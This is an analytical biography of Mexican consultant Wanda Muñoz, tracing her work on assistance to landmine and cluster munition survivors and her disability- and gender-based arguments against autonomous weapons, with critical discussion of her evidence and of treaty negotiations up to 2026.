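# Wanda Muñoz: from assistance to landmine survivors to advocacy on autonomous weapons

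## Who Wanda Muñoz is and the fields she has worked in

Wanda Muñoz, who signs some publications as Wanda Muñoz Jaime, is a Mexican consultant on disability inclusion, assistance to victims of war and humanitarian disarmament (efforts to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people). Since about 2017 she has also worked on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. From 2020 to 2022 she was one of Mexico's experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

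Muñoz came to AI through her work assisting landmine survivors, whereas people who speak publicly about AI tend to come from computing, law or business. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (2024), by Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, is a set of proposals for Mexican AI policy. Its nine signatories include five computer scientists and engineers, and Muñoz is the only one of the nine whose author note mentions disarmament.

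### From mine victims to AI policy

Muñoz began her career around 2005. In *Meet Wanda Muñoz, Mexico*, an undated Nobel Women's Initiative interview from the COVID-19 period, probably 2020, she said she had started working on disability rights and war victims fifteen years earlier. Her early projects helped people with disabilities, particularly those injured by mines and other explosive weapons, claim their rights. She said she went into disarmament because so many of the victims were women and children who had never been combatants.

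By 2007, the year of a Paris workshop on victim assistance, she was working in France for Handicap International, an aid organisation that supports people with disabilities in poor and war-affected countries. It has been called Humanity & Inclusion since 2018. The organisation has worked with mine victims since 1982, according to *Victim assistance in the context of mines and explosive remnants of war* (Hottentot, 2014), a policy paper for its own staff. At first it mainly offered physical rehabilitation, but it later campaigned for the treaties against mines and cluster munitions and expanded its programmes to include schooling, social services and work. In 2014 it was active in more than 40 countries and territories with mines or other unexploded weapons in the ground. The policy paper lists "Wanda Munoz" as one of two main contributors, so she was still writing for the organisation that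 year, as either an employee or a consultant.

Muñoz's years as a consultant are the least clear part of her career. According to the A+ Alliance's *Wanda Muñoz*, an undated entry in the directory of a network for inclusive algorithms, she has twenty years of experience as an international consultant and has worked for non-governmental and UN organisations in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. The entry names only two clients, the Canadian organisations CEIMIA and MILA, which she advised on gender equality, diversity and AI, and it gives no dates for any of the consultancies. One of the few events with a date is from 2019, when, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative, she helped launch a Latin American network of survivors of landmines and explosive remnants of war.

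She joined SEHLAC, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean, at some point after the cluster munitions campaign. SEHLAC brings together disarmament campaigners and local organisations from several countries, including Colombia's campaign against mines and an environmental institute in Chile. Much of its work is explaining weapons issues to officials. TEDIC, a digital rights organisation in Paraguay, arranged for SEHLAC's coordinator, María Pía Devoto, to join a meeting by video and brief Paraguayan state institutions on autonomous weapons.

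SEHLAC is a member of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Muñoz began working on AI through this coalition. The A+ Alliance dates this to 2017 and says she worked first on the law of armed conflict as it applies to autonomous weapons, then on human rights and AI more broadly.

*Activismo en la cuestión de los SAALs* (Serna, Muñoz, Villareal and colleagues, undated) collects testimonies by six Latin American activists about their day-to-day campaigning. Muñoz says she lobbies the foreign ministry, diplomats and legislators, and exchanges knowledge with AI researchers. She also gives talks to students and asks them to think about the companies they will one day work for. She sat on a working group on intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages such as gender, disability, race and poverty combine in one person's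 situation. The group's purpose was to keep the campaign itself from reproducing racism, machismo and prejudice against people with disabilities.

In 2020, Muñoz and the gender and disability specialist Mariana Díaz published *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas*, a report for the Latin American debate on autonomous weapons. That same year, Mexico's foreign ministry nominated Muñoz to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and she joined its working group on responsible AI. Governments launched GPAI in 2020 to bring experts together on AI policy, and in 2024 it became part of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Member countries designate most of the experts, but according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report*, the experts then act "with full independence", so Muñoz spoke for herself and her writing did not bind Mexico.

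Muñoz's professional description changed over these years. The 2020 report describes her as a consultant on inclusion, victim assistance and humanitarian disarmament. By August 2024, the author notes of Ricaurte and colleagues describe her as an independent consultant on gender equality, human rights and AI, and mention disarmament in a later sentence. The same note lists her as a member of the Feminist AI Research Network and of Women for Ethical AI, a platform of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

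That note, dated 10 August 2024, is also the latest dated record of her work. No public document seems to show a position, publication or appearance of hers in 2025 or 2026, so her current role is unknown. Independent consultants often leave few public records, so the lack of them doesn't show that she has stopped working.

### What the biography rests on

Her signed work is the most reliable part of the record and shows what she was working on, when and with whom. Besides the papers from 2014, 2020 and 2024, it includes *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2023, first published online in 2022), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* by Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, including Muñoz.

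Several of her roles are known only from profiles and author notes, which probably repeat what she supplied and were not written by detached observers. The Nobel Women's Initiative interviewed her for a series honouring women activists, and the A+ Alliance promotes the feminist research network she belongs to. UNLIREC, the UN's regional disarmament centre in Lima, included a short entry on her in *Forces of Change IV* (2020), which celebrates Latin American and Caribbean women in disarmament.

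The profiles mostly agree with the other documents they can be checked against. The A+ Alliance lists the International Committee of the Red Cross and the National University of Colombia among her publishers. The 2023 article is consistent with the first, and one of its footnotes cites a 2021 book chapter by Muñoz and Díaz that supports the second. The GPAI dates also agree, since UNLIREC described her nomination as recent in December 2020. The author note in the 2023 article describes her as a current GPAI expert even though her term ended in 2022, but this is consistent because the text was written before the end of that year.

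Other statements, such as those about the regions where she worked as a consultant, are supported only by the profile. The most important, in the introduction to the Nobel Women's Initiative interview, is that she contributed to the victim assistance provisions of the treaty banning cluster munitions. Only documents from the negotiations could confirm this.

### Mine action and the three treaties

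The field in which Muñoz began is called humanitarian mine action. It covers mines and explosive remnants of war, the munitions left behind after fighting that can still explode, and Hottentot traces it to 1988, when the UN first appealed for money to clear mines in Afghanistan. It has five parts:

- clearance, including the surveys that find contaminated land and the release of land once it is safe
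- destruction of stockpiled weapons
- risk education, which teaches people to live near the danger
- advocacy
- victim assistance

Risk education has limits because many victims already know the danger. They farm a mined field because they have no other, or collect unexploded shells to sell as scrap metal. In 2011 monitors counted 4,286 new casualties worldwide. In 2012 Afghanistan had the most known casualties, with 766, followed by Colombia with 496. The real numbers were higher, since many accidents go unrecorded.

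Victim assistance is the duty of states to secure the care, rights and inclusion of the people harmed. "Victim" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech and includes the families of the dead and injured and the communities that live with the contamination. A "survivor" is a person who had an accident with one of these weapons and lived. States have agreed on six elements of assistance: data on who the victims are, medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, social and economic inclusion, and laws and policies that support the other five.

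This duty is based on three treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines and was the first treaty to include victim assistance. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and stay dangerous for years. Its duties towards victims are binding. The third, the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, has been in force since 2008 and obliges states to ensure that people with disabilities enjoy the same rights as everyone else.

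In practice, the disability convention matters a great deal to mine victims. A country that built clinics and schools only for them would exclude people disabled by other causes, such as polio, and would pay for two systems. Hottentot therefore argues for services open to anyone with a disability, whatever its cause. She concludes that a state that truly complied with the disability convention and included victims in its work would also meet its duties under the two weapons treaties. A specialist in mine victims who takes this approach is already a specialist in disability rights, which helps explain why Muñoz moved so easily between the two fields.

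### The law of attack and autonomous weapons

The two weapons treaties belong to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. This law also has general rules for attacks with any weapon, and two of them come up constantly in the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If an ammunition depot stands beside a clinic, for example, distinction allows an attack on the depot but not on the clinic. Under proportionality, the commander must also weigh the likely deaths in the clinic against the value of destroying the depot, and call off the attack if the deaths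 would be excessive.

In her interview, Muñoz described proportionality more loosely, as a rule that force must be "as minimum as possible to achieve its military objective". This is a fair summary of restraint for a general audience, but it omits the weighing of civilian harm against military gain. That weighing is harder to hand over to a machine, so the legal rule supports her case against these weapons better than her paraphrase does.

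Díaz Figueroa and colleagues take their definition of autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross. After a person activates or launches such a weapon, its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and it strikes when that information matches a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to be attacked. For example, a drone might carry the profile of an armoured vehicle and fire at whatever matches it. The person who launched the drone does not choose the particular vehicle, and may not know which one it will strike, or exactly when and where. An anti-personnel mine is similar in that the person who lays it cannot know who will set it off.

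Campaigners usually add the standard of meaningful human control to the definition, which means that a person must understand and decide on each use of force. Muñoz includes this standard in her own description of killer robots as weapons that pick a target and decide whether to attack without such control. Her description and the Red Cross definition can classify the same weapon differently. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, while a crew watches with a hand on the switch, is autonomous in the Red Cross sense, but someone who starts from meaningful human control could argue that it is not a killer robot. Definitions were still an obstacle when Vera Ayala (2026), in *La ONU insiste en un acuerdo que controle las armas autónomas*, explained to Peruvian readers why these weapons are so hard to define.

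The UN debate on autonomous weapons began before Muñoz joined it. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, warned the General Assembly that militaries were working towards machines able to identify and kill human targets. His successor, Christof Heyns, followed with a fuller report in 2013. In 2014 states began discussing the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in 2016 they created a group of governmental experts for it. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues found no clear steps towards agreed rules as of September 2022. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted regulations and prohibitions in place by 2026, according to Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). In November 2026 he was still asking for an agreement.

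## Assistance to victims and the treaty banning cluster munitions

In February 2007 Norway brought governments together in Oslo to start work on a ban on cluster munitions. Those that joined the talks, which became known as the Oslo Process, promised to finish a treaty by 2008 and to ensure care and rehabilitation for survivors and their communities. They still had to decide exactly what a state would owe the people these weapons had injured.

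The Mine Ban Treaty was the obvious model, but it was weak on victim assistance. Its only operative clause on victims obliged states "in a position to do so" to provide assistance, and gave no details. In 2004 its members adopted the Nairobi Action Plan, which listed eleven actions on victim assistance but had no legal force. Campaigners wanted the new treaty to make such commitments legally binding.

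### The Paris workshop

In 2007, Muñoz was Victim Assistance Project Officer at Handicap International in France. She and Wendy Batson, from the organisation's US branch, facilitated a one-day workshop in Paris on 29 October for people with experience of assistance programmes. It followed meetings during the Oslo Process conferences and a month of electronic discussion. Batson and Muñoz then wrote the report, *Recommendations for the Victim Assistance Provisions in a Treaty Banning Cluster Munitions* (2007), which library catalogues list under the organisation's later name, Humanity and Inclusion. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the project, so at least one government at the centre of the talks knew about it.

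Seventeen people took part, including the two facilitators. Some worked for campaigns, aid groups or mine action bodies in Cambodia, Iraq, Tajikistan, Thailand and Zambia, and one came from an association of landmine survivors in Uganda. Four worked for UN bodies. Nine others sent comments, among them Kenneth Rutherford, a landmine survivor and co-founder of the Landmine Survivors Network.

The group's main demand was that victim assistance be a core obligation, as compulsory as clearing land or destroying stockpiles. The state where the victims live would have the main responsibility, since only that state can pass and enforce laws there. Other states would have to help with money, advice and training. Those that had used or produced the weapons would have a "unique responsibility" to ensure this help arrived.

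For poor countries that might lack the money for these measures, Batson and Muñoz cited a principle of human rights law called progressive realisation, which lets a state build up its services over time as its means allow. The state would still have to treat victims without discrimination, take concrete steps, and monitor and report progress from the first day. For example, a government that cannot afford a new rehabilitation centre this year can still repeal a law that keeps people with disabilities out of public jobs.

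In the Paris report, the group also replaced "reintegration", the Mine Ban Treaty's term for the social and economic part of victim assistance, with "inclusion". According to a note, reintegration leaves it to the individual to adapt to existing systems, while inclusion obliges the state and society to remove the barriers. For example, if a boy has lost a leg and his classroom is up two flights of stairs, a reintegration programme might give him a prosthesis and teach him to climb them. Under inclusion, he would still get the prosthesis, but the school would also have to move his class to the ground floor.

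### The recommendations and the final text

States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, seven months after the workshop. It includes most of what the group had asked for.

| Subject | Paris report, November 2007 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the treaty | A separate, detailed article, with mentions in the preamble, general obligations, definitions, and rules on cooperation and reporting | Article 5, with further provisions in the preamble and Articles 2, 6 and 7 |
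| Who is a victim | People killed or injured, their families and affected communities | The same groups (Article 2) |
| Cause of injury | No discrimination between cluster munition victims, other people injured in war and people with disabilities | No discrimination between victims and people injured or disabled by other causes; only needs can justify different treatment |
| National plans | Measurable plans with deadlines, listing existing and required resources | A national plan and budget with timeframes |
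| Participation | Victims, including women and children, take part in planning, implementation and monitoring | States must "closely consult with and actively involve" victims and their organisations |
| Reporting | Yearly public reports, in formats accessible to people with disabilities | A duty to report on victim assistance (Article 7) |

The group wanted victim assistance among the treaty's general obligations, but Article 1, which sets out those obligations, contains only prohibitions. Article 5, on victim assistance, places no special duty on states that have used the weapons. Laos, the country most affected by cluster munitions, therefore has the main duty to assist people injured by bombs that the United States dropped more than fifty years ago.

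### What a victim's child is owed

The wide definition of "victim" matters most to people who were never physically hurt. Batson and Muñoz gave the example of children who leave school to work after a parent's death or injury. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Victim assistance* page, Article 2 covers people who have suffered economic loss or "substantial impairment of the realisation of their rights", and it expressly includes affected families. If a cluster munition killed or injured the parent, these children are victims in their own right, because their families have lost income and they have lost schooling.

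Under Article 5, the state must assess her needs, give her assistance suited to her age and gender, and provide for her social and economic inclusion. In her case, this would mainly mean helping her return to school. The state could, for example, pay her fees and help her parents earn enough that they no longer depend on her wages. The treaty does not specify an amount or a particular benefit, so she could not demand a fixed sum. Under the Paris group's interpretation of human rights law, a poor state could phase in the help but would still have to include her in its plans.

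Under a narrower definition, the girl would have the same right to education as any other child, but no government would have to look for her because of the bomblet. The disability convention protects her father, but Hottentot points out that it does not cover the families of people killed or injured. Practice changed more slowly than the law. Six years after the treaty, Hottentot acknowledged that Handicap International had concentrated on survivors for much of the previous thirty years. She wrote that it now aimed to offer families psychological support, access to school and ways of earning an income.

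### Who shaped the provisions

The Paris report partly supports the Nobel Women's Initiative's statement that Muñoz contributed to these provisions. She co-wrote a detailed proposal during the negotiations, and the final text closely resembles it. But the resemblance doesn't prove influence, because others had already suggested many of the same ideas.

The definition is the clearest case. Batson and Muñoz suggested that the treaty could follow the wording of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which members of the Mine Ban Treaty had endorsed in 2004. That wording already covered economic loss and the impairment of rights. The negotiators added social marginalisation and explicitly mentioned families and communities. The Paris report had called for recognition of families and communities, so it may have contributed to their inclusion, but the basic idea was older.

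The separate article on victim assistance also predates the workshop. In *The origins and influence of victim assistance*, Docherty and Sanders-Zakre (2023) reconstruct the negotiations and find the article, with some human rights language, in the first discussion text of May 2007, five months before the Paris meeting. However, the conferences in Vienna, Wellington and Dublin that greatly expanded the article all came after that meeting, so the report appeared in time to affect the details.

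Docherty and Sanders-Zakre trace most of those details to two earlier documents. The Nairobi Action Plan had already called for psychological support, data on victims and attention to age and gender. The disability convention, which states had adopted two months before the Oslo Process began, was the model for the rules on inclusion, non-discrimination and consultation. They identify three provisions as new:

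- national plans with budgets and timeframes
- the duty to mobilise resources
- the duty to try to follow good practice

The Paris report contains versions of the first two, and these are the most likely places to find the group's influence. Even here the group built on existing practice, since its report mentions that some countries might already have national plans for mine victims.

Docherty and Sanders-Zakre emphasize the role of Rutherford and the Landmine Survivors Network, who led the Cluster Munition Coalition's work on victim assistance. They also describe the Ban Advocates, a group of survivors that Handicap International coordinated. One member was Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost all his limbs in a clearance accident. Markus Reiterer, an Austrian diplomat, and Tirza Leibowitz, a civil society delegate, took part in the talks and later credited the survivors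 with helping to win almost universal support for victim assistance. Mexico belonged to the core group of states behind the treaty, and Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador who had chaired negotiations on the disability convention, prepared a draft for the Wellington conference.

Docherty and Sanders-Zakre mention neither Muñoz nor the Paris workshop in this history. This is only weak evidence that she didn't contribute, because a short legal history leaves out most campaigners. Her report could also plausibly have reached the negotiators through Rutherford, who commented on it, or his colleague Tracey Begley, who attended the workshop. It is therefore fair to say that Muñoz contributed, if that means she was one of many people who worked on the proposals. No known record shows that a delegation took a particular clause from her report.

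Hottentot makes the larger claim that Handicap International campaigned successfully to link victim assistance to the disability convention. This claim comes from the organisation's own policy paper, to which Muñoz was a main contributor, so it is not independent confirmation. The organisation certainly pressed for the link, but the timing of the two treaties and the overlap between their negotiators would have favoured it anyway.

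### Her later work with survivors

The 2014 policy paper addressed a question the treaties had left open, namely why a separate duty towards victims should remain if the disability convention already sets the standard. One answer was that many affected countries had not yet ratified the convention, or had good disability laws that they rarely enforced. There, campaigners could hold governments to the weapons treaties, and other people with disabilities would also benefit because of the rule against discrimination. Hottentot calls victim assistance a "doorway" to the inclusion of everyone with a disability. The paper does not indicate which parts are Muñoz's, though the argument is consistent with the one she and Batson had made in 2007. Hervé Bernard, the other main contributor, had also been at the Paris workshop.

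Muñoz later worked as a consultant on victim assistance and survivors' livelihoods. According to the Paris report, survivors had repeatedly named economic inclusion as the most urgent need in their daily lives.

She also supported the Latin American survivors' network launched in 2019. Such organisations make the treaty's rule on participation workable, since it is hard for a government to consult survivors' representatives where survivors have no organisation. That year, Colombia, El Salvador and Peru were among the countries that told a Mine Ban Treaty conference that more survivors were taking part in their programmes. These are the governments' own reports, and they do not show whether the new network had any influence.

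By the time of the Nobel Women's Initiative interview, Muñoz was researching ways to respond to violence against women and girls with disabilities. She traced her interest to conversations with women survivors. She said that both men and women had lost limbs and livelihoods, but some of the women had also been abandoned by their husbands and left to raise children alone. Many faced discrimination as poor people, victims of war, people with disabilities and women, and Indigenous and Afrodescendent women faced still more. The Paris report had already described female survivors as suffering "multiple discrimination" and called for specific measures to give them access to services, but the 2007 recommendations did not directly address violence, the subject of her later research.

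### How far states have kept their promises

The treaties have brought improvements for some survivors. Docherty and Sanders-Zakre report that by 2015 all seven members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions that had bodies to coordinate victim assistance had involved survivors or their organisations in this work. They also found that programmes set up for victims often served other people with disabilities, as the Paris group had wanted. In Sudan, for example, more than 25 projects reached 1,500 landmine survivors and other people with disabilities. But Janet Lord, a disability rights expert who had represented the Landmine Survivors Network, told them that programmes still needed to involve survivors more meaningfully and hire more people with disabilities.

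Mines Action Canada (2026), summarising that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, reports that states improved their policies on victim assistance, but that this did not improve victims' access to services. Conflict, displacement, damaged health systems and falling aid made things worse.

Victim assistance received only 5% of international funding for mine action in 2024, according to ICBL. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* reports that total funding fell by 5% that year, to $761 million, while funding for victim assistance fell by 23%. ICBL also found that 66% of the money for victim assistance went to Afghanistan, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. These figures imply that victim assistance received about $38 million, of which about $13 million went to all other countries. In 2026, ICBL reported that donors had cut victim assistance again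 in 2025, as their priorities shifted and military budgets grew.

Several states have also left the treaties. Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025, the first by any member. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Survivors in other countries keep their rights, but a state that leaves no longer has a treaty obligation to help pay for their assistance. Other states have since joined, and in late 2026 the Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members and the Convention on Cluster Munitions 112.

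The number of people who need help is growing. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Half of them were children. Mines Action Canada reports at least 1,063 casualties from cluster munitions in the same year, 927 of them in Ukraine. Ukraine has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, so Article 5 does not bind it.

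Laos has joined the treaty, but it depends heavily on foreign money. Its main long-term project supporting victim assistance closed after cuts to USAID, the US government's aid agency. The United States is not a member of the treaty, so it did not breach it by ending the funding. Laos is still obliged to provide the same assistance to victims but has less money to do so.

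## The case against autonomous weapons from disability and gender

When Muñoz began working on mines and cluster munitions, both weapons had already injured thousands of people. Campaigners had a chance to act on autonomous weapons before that happened. She told the Nobel Women's Initiative that she had joined the cluster munitions campaign to secure thorough rules on victim assistance. She later began working on autonomous weapons through SEHLAC.

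People with disabilities worked with Muñoz on this case from early on. In 2020 she published a report with Mariana Díaz, a lawyer who has a disability. Jesús Martínez, a mine survivor from El Salvador who had campaigned for both earlier treaties, and Anderson Henao Orozco, a blind Colombian social worker, contributed to it. All four wrote the 2023 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

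### The 2020 report

Muñoz and Díaz wrote for a region that mostly used AI in industry, finance, health and education, so they had to explain why weapons developed elsewhere should worry people there. Governments might buy or copy them for policing. Traffickers might bring them to criminal groups, as they already do with guns. In 2019 Mexico's foreign minister said that 2.2% of the arms sold in the United States passed into Mexico. Border forces might also use the weapons against migrants.

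The report's general case for a ban comes from a paper that Muñoz presented at a Mexican Senate forum in February 2020. It covers ethics, human rights, the law of armed conflict, security and technology. For example, leaders may start wars more readily if their own soldiers are safe, and hackers may take over a weapon without anyone noticing. A machine-learning system also cannot explain why it attacked, so victims would struggle to establish who was responsible.

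Muñoz and Díaz then argue that designers have in mind a standard person who moves, speaks and reacts in expected ways, and that the weapons would put anyone who differs in greater danger. They cite Article 11 of the disability convention, which obliges states to take all necessary measures to protect people with disabilities in situations of risk, including armed conflict. They call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws that preserve meaningful human control.

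### The 2023 article

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues developed the few pages on disability into a longer argument. Civilian AI systems already make more errors about marginalised groups, and soldiers and police kill disabled people who do not react as expected. In war, disabled people also have more trouble getting aid and justice. An autonomous weapon would combine these problems, so the authors expect it to harm disabled people disproportionately. They would treat its mistakes as the product of discrimination rather than as isolated accidents.

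Besides Article 11, they rely on Article 4(3), which obliges states to consult disabled people closely and involve them in decisions, particularly through their own organisations. They found that no such organisation had spoken at the CCW since at least 2019. They accept that autonomous weapons, unlike mines and cluster munitions, had no survivors to consult, but say that the right to be consulted does not depend on this.

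Article 4(3) gives them a firmer argument than Article 11 does. Article 11 lets states choose how they protect people, so a government could say that careful testing of its weapons is enough. The duty to consult in Article 4(3) applies whatever a government decides, although a government might dispute that weapons talks concern disability.

The authors want a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control through prohibitions and regulations. They ask states to include disabled people in the negotiations by making meetings accessible and funding their attendance. Having given up on the CCW, they urge willing states to negotiate in another forum.

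### How a weapon could misjudge a disabled person

In 2021 Gerard Quinn, then the UN's independent expert on disability rights, asked whether an AI weapon could judge if an assistive device made its user a threat. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues add many other possible errors. A wheelchair or crutches change a person's height, speed and way of moving. Blind people cannot see a warning light. Someone with an intellectual impairment may not understand an order, and someone with a psychosocial impairment may shout, freeze or move suddenly, which a system could classify as dangerous.

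People already make such mistakes. Soldiers in Cameroon shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. Twenty-three people with disabilities died during Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, where telephone and leaflet warnings were less likely to reach disabled people.

This hypothetical example comes from neither work. An army places an autonomous gun beside a road to guard a base. Its target profile covers anyone who crosses a line after a recorded order to stop. A deaf man walking home along the road doesn't hear the order and crosses the line. The sensors detect him and measure his movement correctly, but the gun fires because its designers treated disobedience as a sign of hostility.

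A soldier might have shot him too, but could also have waved or waited a few seconds. The designers could have saved the man by programming the gun not to treat silence as a threat, but not by giving it more accurate sensors. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already supports such a rule, because it requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

No designer can list every way a harmless person might behave, so the argument is strongest against weapons that target people. It applies much less to a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on most others.

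### Bias and the facial recognition figures

In both the 2020 report and her interview, Muñoz cited an MIT study that found facial recognition error rates of 1% for light-skinned men, 19% for dark-skinned men and 35% for dark-skinned women. The figures in the report came from a *New York Times* story.

The study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately three commercial programs classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. An error therefore meant getting someone's gender wrong, not mistaking one person for another. The highest error rates were 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, which match Muñoz's rounded figures. The highest rate for darker-skinned men was 12%, so her 19% is wrong. The 2023 article cites the study directly and gives only the two correct figures, but it still calls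 them errors of "recognition".

They are also out of date. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the three companies' programs later in 2018, the highest error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17%. This supports a common objection to Muñoz's argument, which is that developers can measure and correct bias.

Tests of face matching, which is closer to what she had in mind, suggest that correction has been uneven. Muñoz and Díaz also cited a 2019 US government study in which some programs made as many as 100 times more errors for Black and Asian people than for white men. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a program that British police use to search their database of photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

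None of these programs controlled a weapon, and the tests did not measure errors related to disability. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples concern race and gender, because AI research has largely left disability out. They also say that nobody had documented bias in autonomous weapons, since no one had used them on a large scale. One can reasonably expect similar problems in military systems, but this evidence does not show how large they would be.

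An army could test how its weapons respond to people who use wheelchairs or sign language, and a treaty could require this. The article argues that adding disabled people to the data would not be enough, because disability does not fit into fixed categories. Developers also cannot anticipate every situation in a war. These are good reasons to doubt that testing would remove the danger, but it might still reduce it.

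### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, since they don't feel fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. Muñoz and Díaz concede that autonomous weapons might reduce military deaths, but they expect more danger for civilians because no person would weigh all the circumstances before an attack. They note that at least 82% of the people killed in Colombia's conflict between 1958 and 2018 were civilians.

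That figure does not help their case much, because people chose those targets. The cases from Cameroon and Gaza do not help much either, because they could equally support a search for something better than human judgment.

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reply that people can at least answer for what they do, but their own evidence shows that they rarely do. The United States disciplined nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In Colombia, a special court said soldiers may have killed 6,402 civilians and presented them as combatants, but by 2021 only eleven people had been recognised as criminally responsible. Human control therefore does not guarantee justice, but it gives investigators someone to question.

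It is still unclear whether autonomous weapons would kill more or fewer civilians, and the answer probably depends on the weapon and where it is used. A system that attacks tanks in a desert may perform well even if one that attacks people in a city would not.

### Whether a machine could follow the law

Muñoz made a bolder legal claim in the interview, that it was "impossible to program a machine to respect principles" such as distinction and proportionality, "no matter how advanced" it was. The claim covers all future machines, and she gave no proof of it. AI systems have since become much better at interpreting images, and in some settings one might tell soldiers from civilians more reliably than a frightened recruit. Proportionality is harder to assess because the military value of a target changes during a battle, but a commander could set limits in advance, for example by forbidding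 an attack when more than a certain number of people are nearby.

She also said that these laws are for humans and not for robots, which is a stronger argument. The laws require commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will strike, or when, cannot weigh the harm of that particular attack, however good the software is.

Russia and the United States, among others, say existing law is enough because it covers every weapon. Some governments have called a treaty premature because nobody yet knows what these weapons would do. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues answer that remote warfare already gives a good idea of their effects. Survivors of drone attacks in Yemen described constant fear, and some children had stopped going to school. But the authors admit they cannot know whether those weapons were autonomous. Drones under full human control can also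 cause the same fear.

Their argument about responsibility is a better answer. They cite Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who concluded that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all likely escape liability. The state does remain responsible for whatever its forces launch, as a government could respond, but that may be of little use to a victim who wants compensation or a trial. New rules could specify in advance who must answer for an attack.

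### The decision to kill

Muñoz objects on moral grounds to a machine deciding, more or less on its own, whether a person lives or dies. The 2020 report calls this an attack on human dignity. The objection does not depend on accuracy. Even a weapon that never hit a civilian would kill soldiers because sensor data matched a profile, without anyone having considered them as people.

Critics can point out that killing people with an artillery shell respects them no more than killing them with an autonomous weapon, and that someone still chooses to launch the autonomous weapon. They can also ask whether a ban would be right if these weapons turned out to save many lives. Anyone who puts dignity first has to accept that more people might die under a ban, and testing the weapons cannot settle whether protecting dignity justifies those deaths. So far, supporters of autonomous weapons have not shown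 that the weapons would save lives.

### Policing and armed men

Muñoz expected autonomous weapons to spread quickly from armies to police forces. She pointed out that governments were already using facial recognition against protesters, and the 2023 article adds that police have acquired other weapons designed for war. Human rights law allows police to kill only as a last resort, so one can object that most such uses would already be illegal. She would presumably reply that police already break this rule, and that their victims are often disabled. The article cites an estimate that disabled people make up between a third and a half of the people US police kill, although the 2020 report notes that the US has no reliable national database.

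The CCW deals with armed conflict, so even a strong agreement there would not cover most policing. National laws, which the 2020 report also called for, could cover it.

Muñoz and Díaz base their argument from gender on three claims: men own most weapons, a harmful ideal of masculinity treats violence as proof of strength, and more weapons bring more violence against women. They report that in Mexico, between 2007 and 2018, firearm killings of women rose by 200% in the home and by 500% in public places. They argue that autonomous weapons would become another tool for this violence once armed groups or civilians obtained or copied them.

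This is the weakest part of the case. The figures concern ordinary guns, which are cheap and easy to keep in a house, unlike most autonomous weapons. Small armed drones are a more plausible danger, since Mexican criminal groups have already dropped explosives from commercial ones, but their victims would not mainly be women. According to the report itself, young men in Rio de Janeiro are 24 times more likely than women to die from armed violence.

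The report also says that a targeting system with a built-in stereotype of how men and women look, dress and speak may misjudge people who don't fit it, including many LGBTI people. The same reasoning extends to men, since a system that took being young and male as a sign of being a fighter would endanger male civilians most.

### The negotiations up to November 2026

Muñoz and Díaz wanted Latin America to lead the way to a treaty, as it had in 1967 when it became the first region to declare itself free of nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference in Belén, where more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement.

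The CCW moved more slowly. In 2023 its members asked their expert group to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, reported in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that by early September 2026, 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's members, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. It also counted 130 states that supported a binding instrument in general, up from the 83 that Díaz Figueroa and colleagues had reported four years earlier.

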